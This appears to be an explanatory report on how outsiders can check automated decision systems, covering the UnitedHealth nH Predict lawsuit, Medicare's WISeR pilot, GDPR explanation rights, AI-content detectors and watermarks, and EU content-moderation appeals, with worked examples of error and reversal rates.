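nH Predict is a tool that naviHealth, a company UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, uses for patients who go to a nursing facility after a hospital stay. It estimates how long a patient will stay, how much therapy they will need and where similar patients went afterwards, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026).

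Patients and the estates of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used the tool in place of doctors to end coverage. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, recounts this in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026).

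The 90% error rate that news coverage often attributes to nH Predict is an allegation, and it covers only the denials that patients appealed. The plaintiffs allege that about 90% of those denials were overturned, but also that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 1,000 denials would lead to two appeals, and nobody would have tested the other 998. Medicare Advantage insurers as a group lost more than 80% of appeals in 2023, according to figures Potter cites, so a high reversal rate is not unique to this tool.

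Internal documents are stronger evidence. The health news site STAT reported that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, and Potter adds that staff who missed it risked discipline. Such a target would make the forecast almost a quota. Even if the forecast was an unbiased average, a patient who recovered more slowly than similar patients would make the target harder to meet for the employee handling the case.

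UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to refuse care. It says that about 2,000 care coordinators can approve coverage but can't deny it, and that only physicians make denials, without relying on the tool. It also says that coordinators use the tool to help schedule reviews of whether a patient should stay, though they set the dates by their own clinical judgement. A forecast of a shorter stay could still lead to an earlier review, and so an earlier chance to end coverage, even if a physician made every denial without using the tool.

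The judge, John Tunheim, dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims continue because UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept that promise, and they don't settle whether the patients were medically entitled to more care.

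In March 2026 the plaintiffs won access to much of what an outsider would want to see. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on several subjects:

- how nH Predict works, why naviHealth developed it, and whether it was meant to supplant physicians
- the savings UnitedHealth expected on care after hospital, including from buying naviHealth
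- performance reviews, pay and discipline for the staff who recommend such care
- the work of UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board, and its members' names
- government investigations into its use of AI for these claims

But the court did not require UnitedHealth to hand over the source code, data, rules or medical guidelines behind the tool, because it considered them irrelevant to a contract claim. The plaintiffs may therefore learn what UnitedHealth wanted from nH Predict without being able to rerun it the way the reporters reran Rotterdam's system. The documents UnitedHealth must produce go to the plaintiffs' lawyers and not automatically to the public. *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* (Hilton, 2026) reports that the company had until that date to deliver tens of thousands of them.

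In the same order, the court cited a 2024 Senate staff report which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase makes the plaintiffs' account more plausible, but it doesn't separate the tool's effect from that of naviHealth's staff, who took over the reviews in the same month.

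No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts. In September 2026 the company again denied the allegations and noted that the court had not certified a class, so the plaintiffs couldn't yet sue on behalf of all affected members (UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026)). The plaintiffs say that members overpaid for plans that promised review by clinicians (Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al.'s *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026)). The court has let UnitedHealth raise the filed-rate doctrine in its defense, which can bar damages that would require a court to second-guess prices filed with a regulator.

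*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class and set 6 December 2027 as the trial-ready date. These dates may have changed, because the court has since asked both sides to propose new deadlines, and the docket kept by Georgetown Law lists another scheduling order from 18 September.

So far there is a clear financial incentive and reported evidence of pressure on staff to follow the forecasts, but no public evidence that anyone altered the model to make its forecasts shorter.

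### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. In January 2026, a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began requiring advance approval for more than a dozen procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that six private technology companies review the requests and that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) invited them to use AI. CMS's *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), which announced the pilot, cited private plans that could approve some requests almost instantly when the coverage criteria were very clear.

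The companies' pay depends on refusals. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that CMS calculates their pay from "requests that did not result in a paid claim". If a doctor treats a patient without asking first, the company reviews the bill before Medicare pays it. According to CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology*, if the bill is refused, CMS takes the amount Medicare would have paid, applies a discount and a payment rate, and adjusts the result for the company's accuracy and timeliness. If the fee came to 15% of the bill, for example, refusing a $10,000 procedure would earn the company $1,500, and approving it would earn nothing.

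CMS attached safeguards to these terms. A human clinician must review every denial, and the company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. CMS can also cut payments or demand corrective action, and its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says CMS may do this to companies that fail to provide working online portals. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) covers an exemption programme for providers, so the programme's existence is public.

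The appeal rule is weaker than it looks. Suppose patients appeal a share *a* of refusals and win a share *w* of those appeals. If the cases are worth about the same, the company keeps

$$1 - a \times w$$

of its pay for refusals. With 10% appealing and 80% of them winning, it keeps 92%. A company that refused doubtful requests would still come out ahead unless the accuracy adjustment cost it more, and that depends on who measures accuracy and how. The clinician's review might help more, but the Michigan figures show that human involvement can leave a great many errors in place.

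Outsiders learned how the pilot was going partly through a lawsuit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for CMS's records in March 2026. Cohen (2026) writes in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that about 1,000 pages the EFF published in September show widespread delays and denials, as well as reports of patient harm. Doctors and patients had already complained to KFF Health News, as Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. According to Hanson, a further batch, public since 27 October, contains letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies between January and March about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials. CMS was therefore monitoring the companies, but the public learned what it had found about seven months later, through a lawsuit.

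*Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026) reports that use of the affected services fell significantly as soon as the pilot began. The drop alone doesn't show whether patients lost wasteful care, which CMS would consider a success, or care they needed. It also doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because the paperwork for approval can deter doctors whether a person or an AI reviews the request.

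Total spending will be an even worse guide. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, an analysis by a health policy research group, says most spending on the pilot's services goes to skin substitutes, whose prices CMS cut nationwide the day the pilot started. CMS expects the cut to reduce Medicare's spending on them by nearly 90% in 2026. A company could therefore appear to have saved a lot of money that year even if its model had very little effect.

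WISeR has a documented financial incentive, and CMS itself questioned some companies' denials, but neither fact shows that a company changed a threshold to raise its fees. To find out, an outsider would need each company's denial rates over time for similar patients and a record of when it changed its software.

### What an individual explanation can reveal

In the EU, people can demand an explanation of certain automated decisions about them without first suing. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the EU Court of Justice explained what that means in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When the customer asked how the assessment worked, the information provided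 implied good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

The Court held that the operator must explain, in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually used to reach the result from the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result.

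An operator can't refuse disclosure simply by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed material to the regulator or the court, which weighs the operator's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose. The same applies to material that contains other people's data. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access where trade secrets were at stake. A regulator or court can therefore check the operator's explanation against the underlying material, but only if someone has brought a case.

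A truthful explanation of one decision may not reveal a pattern across many. For example, an insurer might quietly require an income of €30,000 from applicants in one town and €25,000 from everyone else. A resident of that town who earns €28,000 might learn that €2,000 more would have changed the result. That is correct and useful, but the resident wouldn't learn that €28,000 would have been enough in the next town. Applicants could discover the difference by comparing many explanations, or a regulator could find it by testing the whole system.

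The GDPR right also covers only fully automated decisions. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, the Court held that a score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An operator whose staff really decide each case can argue more strongly that the right doesn't apply. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether staff review each case or just sign off on the system's output.

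The EU's AI Act will narrow that gap. It classes AI systems as high-risk if public bodies use them to judge eligibility for essential benefits, or if companies use them to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Operators will have to keep logs and assign competent people to oversee these systems. People affected by a decision will be able to ask what role the system played, even if a human made the final choice.

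These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The insurance category explicitly covers risk assessment and pricing but not claims handling, so a private insurer's tool like nH Predict might fall outside it.

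## Who checks the tools that rule on whether content is real or AI-made?

When a detector flags a student's essay as AI-written, the student rarely has proof of a mistake as good as a payslip, which can show that a benefits office got someone's income wrong. The same is true of a journalist whose editor rejects an article because a detector flagged it. Both depend on the company behind the detector to build it well and run it honestly.

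People use three kinds of tool to check whether content is real or AI-made. Statistical detectors estimate from the content itself whether AI made it, watermark detectors look for a hidden signal that the AI system inserted, and provenance checkers read a signed record attached to the file. With each kind, a different party has the power to slant the verdict.

### Statistical detectors

A statistical detector is an ordinary classifier that learns from examples of human and AI-made content. It needs no help from the company whose AI produced the content, so it could in principle detect content from any AI. But it relies on typical patterns, so it can mislabel the work of people whose writing resembles AI's. In the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a set of voluntary rules for the EU, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) judged the method not yet mature enough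 to meet the EU's legal standard.

The company that trains the detector controls the training examples, the model and the threshold. If it also sells a text generator, it could leave that generator's writing out of the AI examples, and the detector would probably label more of that writing as human. An outsider could find the gap by testing texts from several generators, but the gap might be accidental, because developers often train on whatever AI text is easiest to get.

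### Why a 1% error rate can mislead

Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector, and AI wrote 10% of them. The tool catches 90% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | AI-written essays | Human-written essays | All essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 900 | 90 | 990 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,910 | 9,010 |

Of the 990 flags, 90 are wrong, or one in eleven. In general, if AI wrote a share *p* of the essays, and the tool catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the share of flags that are wrong is

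$$\frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + sp}.$$

The result depends heavily on *p*, which the university doesn't know. If AI wrote only 1% of the essays, the same tool would make 90 correct flags and 99 wrong ones. The seller could truthfully advertise a 1% error rate even though more than half of the students it flagged were innocent.

Overall accuracy hides this problem and would also hide tuning. The tool in the table classifies 98.1% of the essays correctly. If the operator lowered the threshold until the tool flagged 3% of human essays, wrong flags would triple to 270, but accuracy would fall only to 96.3%, even if the tool caught no more AI essays than before. A company that sells rewriting help to people with flagged essays would have a reason to lower the threshold.

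### The Workado case

In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, acted against Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI. The company sold tools for writing marketing material and also offered an AI Content Detector. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado advertised the detector as 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, Claude and other AI systems, and said it had trained the detector on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

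The FTC alleged that Workado had neither built the model nor tested it on the marketing copy its customers submitted. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took its 98.3% figure from the students' tests on academic text. On a mix of human and AI text from outside academia, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI text.

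Announcing the case, an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss", and the FTC described the 53% as the detector's accuracy. The 53% is the share of AI texts the model caught, whereas accuracy also counts the human texts it correctly passed. A coin toss would flag half of all human writing, and the model probably flagged far less. If half of the test texts were human, and the 53.2% and the 74.5% overall accuracy come from the same test, the model correctly passed about 95.8% of human texts, because the average of 53.2% and 95.8% is 74.5%, and wrongly flagged about 4%. Its flags would still be a poor basis for accusing anyone. Among the university's 10,000 essays, it would make 532 correct flags and 378 wrong ones, so about two in five would be wrong.

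Workado also had a financial reason to flag a lot of text, because any flag, right or wrong, was a chance to sell a rewrite. It warned in advertisements that AI-flagged writing could hurt search rankings and grades, and offered a paraphrasing tool to fix it. In one, it promoted the detector as able to flag even human writing if it sounded robotic. Subscribers paying $49 a month got suggested rewrites of flagged passages, and Workado later advertised that it could turn AI text into "undetectable AI content". But the FTC accused Workado of exaggerating the detector's accuracy, not of tuning it to produce more flags.

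Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC approved the final order by three votes to none. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, bars the company from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence. Workado must keep that evidence, email its customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance. The FTC's staff may also pose as customers, so they could test the detector without Workado knowing.

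Customers can't do much checking of their own under the FTC's order against Workado. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector for independent testing. The FTC refused, saying the ban on unsupported claims was enough. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) had listed a requirement that Workado post the supporting evidence on its website, but the final order doesn't include it.

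The advertised figure was easy to refute because the students had published both their model and its test results. Outsiders would have no such records to check if a company trained its own detector and kept the results private.

### Watermark detectors

A watermark detector looks for a signal that a generator deliberately puts into its output. In text, the signal lies in the choice of words. A language model writes piece by piece, and at many points several words would do. Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work* explains how a secret key influences these choices. The system uses the key and the recent text to decide which possible next words count as matches, and then favours them, so it might write "solid" instead of "strong". The detector uses the same key to count the matches. Text written without the key would contain only about as many matches as chance predicts.

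In a simplified version, half of the suitable words count as matches at each point where the model has a free choice. If a text has *n* free choices and *k* matches, the detector can calculate

$$z = \frac{k - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2},$$

which measures how far the count is above chance, in standard deviations. Suppose watermarking raises the share of matches to 65%. A text with 200 free choices would then have about 130 matches and a score of 4.2, which fewer than one in 10,000 human texts would reach by luck. With 20 free choices, 13 matches give a score of only 1.3, and about 13% of human texts would have at least as many.

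Short texts are therefore hard to judge. In a sample paragraph of 55 words, Every marks eight places where a similar word could have worked. At that rate, a text needs about 140 words to contain 20 such choices and almost 1,400 to contain 200.

The best-known watermark is Google's SynthID, which covers images, audio, video and text. Google had used it on more than 20 billion pieces of content by the time it added image checks to its Gemini app, according to the company's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the companies Google works with on such tools. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic has said the watermark in Claude's text is a version of Google's method, but has not said how the two differ.

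These detectors can't recognise AI content in general. Google's detector, for example, finds only SynthID watermarks, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Google’s SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content*. If it finds none, the content may still come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID.

Google has published the code for its text watermark, but a detector also needs the key. Companies have good reason to keep their keys secret, since someone who had one could forge the mark or learn how to remove it. But outsiders then have to take the company's word for the result. The company could leave the mark out of an important customer's text, or deny finding one in an embarrassing image from its own generator. It could also claim to have found one in a genuine photograph it wanted people to doubt.

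An outsider can generate texts with an ordinary account and see whether the detector recognises them as AI-made. This test would expose a detector that often misses the company's normal output, but not an exemption for one customer, whose texts the outsider doesn't have.

The company also decides who may use the detector. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says its text detector is in private preview, open to bodies such as regulators, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational organisations, and to some businesses that need to check their own Claude output. A university could therefore accuse a student on the evidence of a detector that the student could not use. Anthropic says it plans to expand access, and warns that a mark is not conclusive, because people also use Claude to proofread or translate their own work. The detector might flag a student who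 only asked Claude to correct their grammar, and miss one who used it dishonestly and then rewrote the result, since heavy editing or paraphrasing can remove the mark.

Google opened its detector portal to early testers in 2025, with a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers, according to Google's *SynthID Detector*. People can also ask the Gemini app whether AI made an image. Gemini checks for the SynthID watermark and adds "its own reasoning", which amounts to a statistical detector. Users need to know which part of the answer rests on the watermark, because the rest is a guess by a model that Google can retrain or instruct.

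### Signed provenance records

The third kind of tool relies on C2PA, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera or AI program that supports it attaches a record of where a file came from, computes a fingerprint of the content, and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. Adobe, the BBC and several camera makers have adopted the standard, according to *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026).

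Checking a signature requires no secret, so outsiders can do it themselves. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* offers a free checker that runs in the user's browser, so the file never leaves their device. If a company's checker gave a false answer about a signature, someone could show this by checking the file with another program that follows the same standard.

But a signature proves only who made a statement. A dishonest signer could certify an AI image as a photograph. Since anyone can create a signing key, a checker also needs a list of signers to trust. Whoever keeps that list could admit business partners quickly and make a rival or a small newsroom wait. Meanwhile, the newsroom's genuine photographs would look unverified. The newsroom would at least know it was missing from the list and could complain, unlike a user whose posts a platform secretly ranks lower.

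The records are also easy to lose, since taking a screenshot, converting a file or saving it again can remove them. A missing record is therefore very weak evidence of whether a picture is real. A social network that strips records from uploads, or shows them only for some accounts, has considerable influence over what its users believe.

| Tool | Who controls the verdict | How they could favour someone | What outsiders can check |
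|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical detector | The company that trains it and sets the threshold | Pass its own generator's output as human | Verdicts on content of known origin |
| Watermark detector | The company that holds the key | Leave a customer's output unmarked, or deny finding a mark | Verdicts on output they generated themselves |
| Provenance checker | The signer, and whoever chooses the trusted signers | Sign a false record, or leave a rival off the list | The signature itself |

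### When one company sells the generator and the detector

Google and Anthropic both run detectors for content from their own generators. Some customers prefer text that nobody can trace to AI, so a company that marks and detects its output thoroughly may lose them to one that doesn't.

The conflict is worse for a statistical detector, because its operator could tune it to flag competitors' content more readily than content from the operator's own generator. A watermark detector does not classify a rival's unmarked content, so its operator has fewer ways to cheat. This is a reason to keep watermark results separate from a chatbot's assessment of the same image.

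To find out whether a company favours its own generator, an outsider would need separate error rates for each generator, measured on texts of the same length and kind.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-made. The rule has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). A company that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

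Organisations that use these systems have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission approved draft guidelines on these transparency rules in July 2026, but they apply only once it has formally adopted them in every EU language, according to its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).

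Bontcheva and colleagues' code of practice sets out the details. The European Commission says that about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, and that signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, while others must show that their own measures are adequate. Google and Anthropic have signed. The code generally requires a signed record and a watermark on images, audio and video. Plain text can't carry a record, so it needs only the watermark, and very short text needs neither.

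Signatories must also offer a detector for their own marks, generally free of charge. They may restrict the detector for text watermarks to verified experts while it remains less reliable. This protects people from misleading results, but it also prevents people facing an accusation from checking the accusation themselves. As far as technically feasible, each result must show whether it is based on a signed record, a watermark or a statistical estimate.

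Outsiders could find it especially useful that users can ask for a signed copy of a detection result, which must include a fingerprint of the content, an identifier for the detector and the time. Suppose a newspaper checks a politician's photograph in March and the detector finds a watermark, but in May it finds none in the same file. The two signed results would prove that the answer had changed. They might not show why, since the code doesn't require them to include the detector's version. But even if the detector had been replaced, the new one would have to recognise older marks, so the newspaper would have definite evidence to take to a regulator.

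The rules on testing are weaker. Under the code, companies should keep their detectors' error rates low, but it sets no figure. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test their detectors on their own benchmarks. They may invite independent experts but don't have to. Regulators can request the documentation and access to the tools. In *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, Garina (2026) expects much to depend on how regulators assess compliance.

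Checking content of unknown origin is also laborious. Fact-checkers have had to upload an image to each AI company's system in turn, according to CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The code's signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a public signal in the content showing which detector to use. If one company ran the shared service, it could slant the results for everyone, so outsiders would still want to be able to query each detector directly.

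The marking duty applies only to companies whose systems generate or manipulate content. A company that sells only a statistical detector can sign the code voluntarily, but Article 50 doesn't require it to test the detector or publish its error rates. If a university relies on such a tool, Article 50 gives its students no way to check the verdict.

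## What can appeals reveal about a classifier?

A social media user in the EU whose post is removed has more ways to object than a student whose work an AI detector flags. Each appeal checks one of the classifier's decisions, and people have filed many millions of appeals. But the people who appeal aren't a random sample of everyone the classifier has assessed, so the results are a better guide to single decisions than to the classifier as a whole.

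### From the notice to the courtroom

When a social network removes a post, such as the angry billing complaint from the first section, its statement of reasons must also tell the user whether it used automation and how to appeal.

Under Article 20 of the DSA, the user then has at least six months to complain to the network, free of charge. If the complaint shows that the post broke no rule, the network must restore it. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, so the network can't leave it to software alone. Human supervision helps less with self-serving tuning than with honest mistakes, because the staff work for the operator. If their guidance treats naming an executive as abuse, they will reject the complaint.

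Article 21 lets the user go to an out-of-court dispute body, a private organisation that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei count eleven of these bodies in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (2026). All are currently free for users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. A body has 90 days to decide, or 180 in complex cases, according to the Czech regulator CTU's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*. The platform must engage in good faith, but the body can't force it to comply with the decision.

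Only a court can do that. The user can sue at any stage, but in most EU countries the loser pays at least part of the winner's costs, which is a lot to risk over one post.

| Step | Who decides | Who pays | Does the result bind the platform? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons | The platform | The platform | It is the platform's own decision |
| Internal complaint (Article 20) | The platform | The platform | It is the platform's own decision |
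| Dispute body (Article 21) | A certified private body | The platform, win or lose | No |
| Court | A judge | Usually the loser, at least in part | Yes |

The law drew on a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, in which outside review made a platform's decisions more accurate. The experiment's rulings were binding, and complainants got their fee back only if they won. EU lawmakers later made rulings under the law non-binding for fear of creating private courts, and competition between the review bodies drove users' fees to zero. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the present system improves moderation.

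Sullivan and colleagues argue that free complaints encourage quantity over quality. They write from the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, which runs a working group of platforms, and platforms pay for the cases. But the concern is reasonable, because a body that charges platforms for cases and competes for users has a reason to attract complaints, and perhaps to decide them in users' favour.

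### What Meta promised in 2026

In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that people appealing on Facebook and Instagram couldn't attach evidence or explain why they disagreed with a decision. Meta denied breaking the law. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made a set of commitments from Meta legally binding and gave it four months to carry them out, according to *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

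Meta will add a text box to its appeal form and let users attach up to three files. Someone who has lost a Facebook page could, for example, send proof that they own it. Reporting illegal content will take two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, questions whether a text box and an attachment will be enough, since Meta apparently also automates part of its complaint handling. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored documented more than 700 reports of online censorship across Europe in 2026, wants Meta to explain who will look at the evidence and what part automation will play. The Commission said closing the case did not mean it had found Meta in full compliance with the rules on reporting content.

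The announced changes give outsiders no new data about how Meta decides appeals, and they may make the existing figures harder to compare over time. If more people with good evidence appeal, Meta's reversal rate could rise in 2027 even if its classifiers stay the same.

### Rulings on the merits and rulings by default

Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, asks the platform for the disputed content in each eligible case. If the platform doesn't provide it within 30 days, the body may rule in the user's favor by default. A default ruling shows that the platform didn't cooperate, but not that its classifier was wrong.

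Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists 10,285 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026, most of which (7,378) were defaults. In the other 2,907 cases, the Centre's staff reviewed the content and overturned the platform's decision 1,714 times, or 59%. If defaults count as losses, the platforms lost 88% of all cases.

The figures for User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, come from *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026).

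| | Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | User Rights, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes received | More than 24,000 | 8,749 |
| Disputes it could not take | Almost half | 4,281 |
| Platform decisions rejected after a review of the merits | 59% | 72.1% |
| Platform decisions rejected overall | 88% | 84.4% |

User Rights based its decision on missing information in 66% of the cases where a platform had restricted content and was expected to provide that information. It ruled for the user in nearly all of the decisions made on that basis.

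Appeals Centre Europe ruled on nearly 1,800 removals of users' posts but saw the content in only about 590 cases, and it overturned 52% of those. The platforms' error rate across all 1,800 could therefore be anywhere from about 17%, if they were right in every case where the content was missing, to about 84%, if they were wrong in every one. A platform could improve its record by withholding the posts whose removal it would find hardest to defend, though the Centre doesn't accuse any platform of doing so.

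The gap is widest for suspended accounts. Meta sent Appeals Centre Europe the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram suspensions. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find it. Google's YouTube said in 2025 that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data, according to *Social media platforms not cooperating on EU content disputes* (2025). The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement, but Google supplied only two of more than 850 items that the Centre requested between October 2025 and September 2026, according to the Centre's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

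In those twelve months the Centre received 43,000 disputes and overturned the platform's decision in 74% of the cases where it could review the content, up from 59% in its previous report. Scam cases, which it had begun to take, explain only a small part of the rise. The Centre found violations in 86% of more than 1,000 reported scam posts that platforms had left up, but it reviewed nearly 5,000 cases in all, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). Without the scam cases, the rate would still have been about 71%. Platforms may also have made more mistakes, or people may have brought stronger cases.

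Winning an appeal often doesn't change how the platform handles the content. Platforms ended up handling content as User Rights recommended in 64.9% of its cases, but the rate was close to 90% for TikTok and only about 13% for Meta. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't get consistent information about whether platforms carry out its rulings. It issued more than 1,000 rulings on hate speech cases from three civil society groups, and knows of only a handful that platforms carried out.

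Eder and colleagues have an interest in the system's growth because they work for User Rights and for Tremau, a company that sells moderation software. But platforms must publish their own figures for the rulings they implement, so outsiders can check Eder and colleagues' figures against them. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, carried out by outside researchers, lists information exchange and the implementation of rulings among five problem areas.

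### The Oversight Board

Meta created the Oversight Board, which has ruled on Meta's moderation decisions since January 2021. Users anywhere in the world can apply to the Board after Meta rejects their appeal, and Meta can also refer cases. The Board chooses which cases to hear. Meta has promised to follow the Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The Board's policy recommendations are only advice, but Meta has to respond to them publicly.

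In 2023 the Board received about 400,000 appeals and issued just over 50 decisions, reversing Meta in about nine out of ten. The Board selects cases that raise important questions, and Meta often admits a mistake as soon as a case is picked. This reversal rate is therefore almost useless as an estimate of how often Meta is wrong.

The Board is more useful for finding out how a mistake happened, because it can question Meta. In 2020 Instagram's automated system removed a Brazilian user's post about breast cancer symptoms, although the rules allowed nudity for that purpose. Meta restored the post and asked the Board to drop the case. The Board ruled anyway, and Meta later improved how its systems read text in such images, so that more of the images went to human reviewers.

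A case from Colombia revealed a longer-lasting fault. Meta had mistakenly added a cartoon about police violence to a bank of images that its systems remove automatically, and the systems then removed it from many users' posts. Of these users, 215 appealed, and 98% of them won. The appeals gave Meta overwhelming evidence of the mistake, but it corrected only the individual posts and left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case in 2022.

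The Board has also examined a threshold change. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the scores at which its classifiers removed certain content. Instagram then removed a video showing the aftermath of a strike near Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza and rejected the user's appeal. The Board found that no person had reviewed the post at either stage. It found no commercial motive, but a secret change made for profit could leave the same evidence, which an ordinary rejection notice would not reveal.

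Critics doubt the Board's independence because Meta pays for it. Meta put $130 million into a trust in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. It also chose the first co-chairs, helped them choose the other founding members, and can decide whether to give more. But Meta can't take back what it has given the trust or dismiss a member over a ruling, and the Board has often embarrassed the company, for example over its cross-check programme. In December 2025 the Board said Meta had adopted 75% of its more than 300 recommendations.

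The Board seems free to rule against Meta. A more serious weakness is that it depends on Meta for information, which limited it in the cross-check case. It also can't stop Meta from changing policy. In April 2025, three months after major changes to Meta's rules had taken effect, the Board criticised the company for announcing them "hastily".

Appeals Centre Europe also has ties to the Board. It started with a grant from the Board's trust, and its chief executive, Thomas Hughes, previously directed the Board's administration. There is no obvious sign that these ties have made the Centre lenient towards Meta. It overturned 55% of the Facebook removals it reviewed and 47% of the Instagram removals, compared with 49% for TikTok.

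### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts and 5% of the removals are wrong. People whose posts broke no rule appeal 20% of the time, and the rest appeal 2% of the time. A reviewer who makes no mistakes decides every appeal.

| | Wrong removals | Correct removals | All removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |
| Appeals | 1,000 | 1,900 | 2,900 |
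| Reversals | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The reviewer reverses 1,000 of the 2,900 appeals, or 34.5%, although only 5% of the removals were wrong. In general, if a share *e* of removals is wrong, and a share *a* of the wrongly affected users and a share *b* of the others appeal, the reversal rate is

$$\frac{ea}{ea + (1-e)b}.$$

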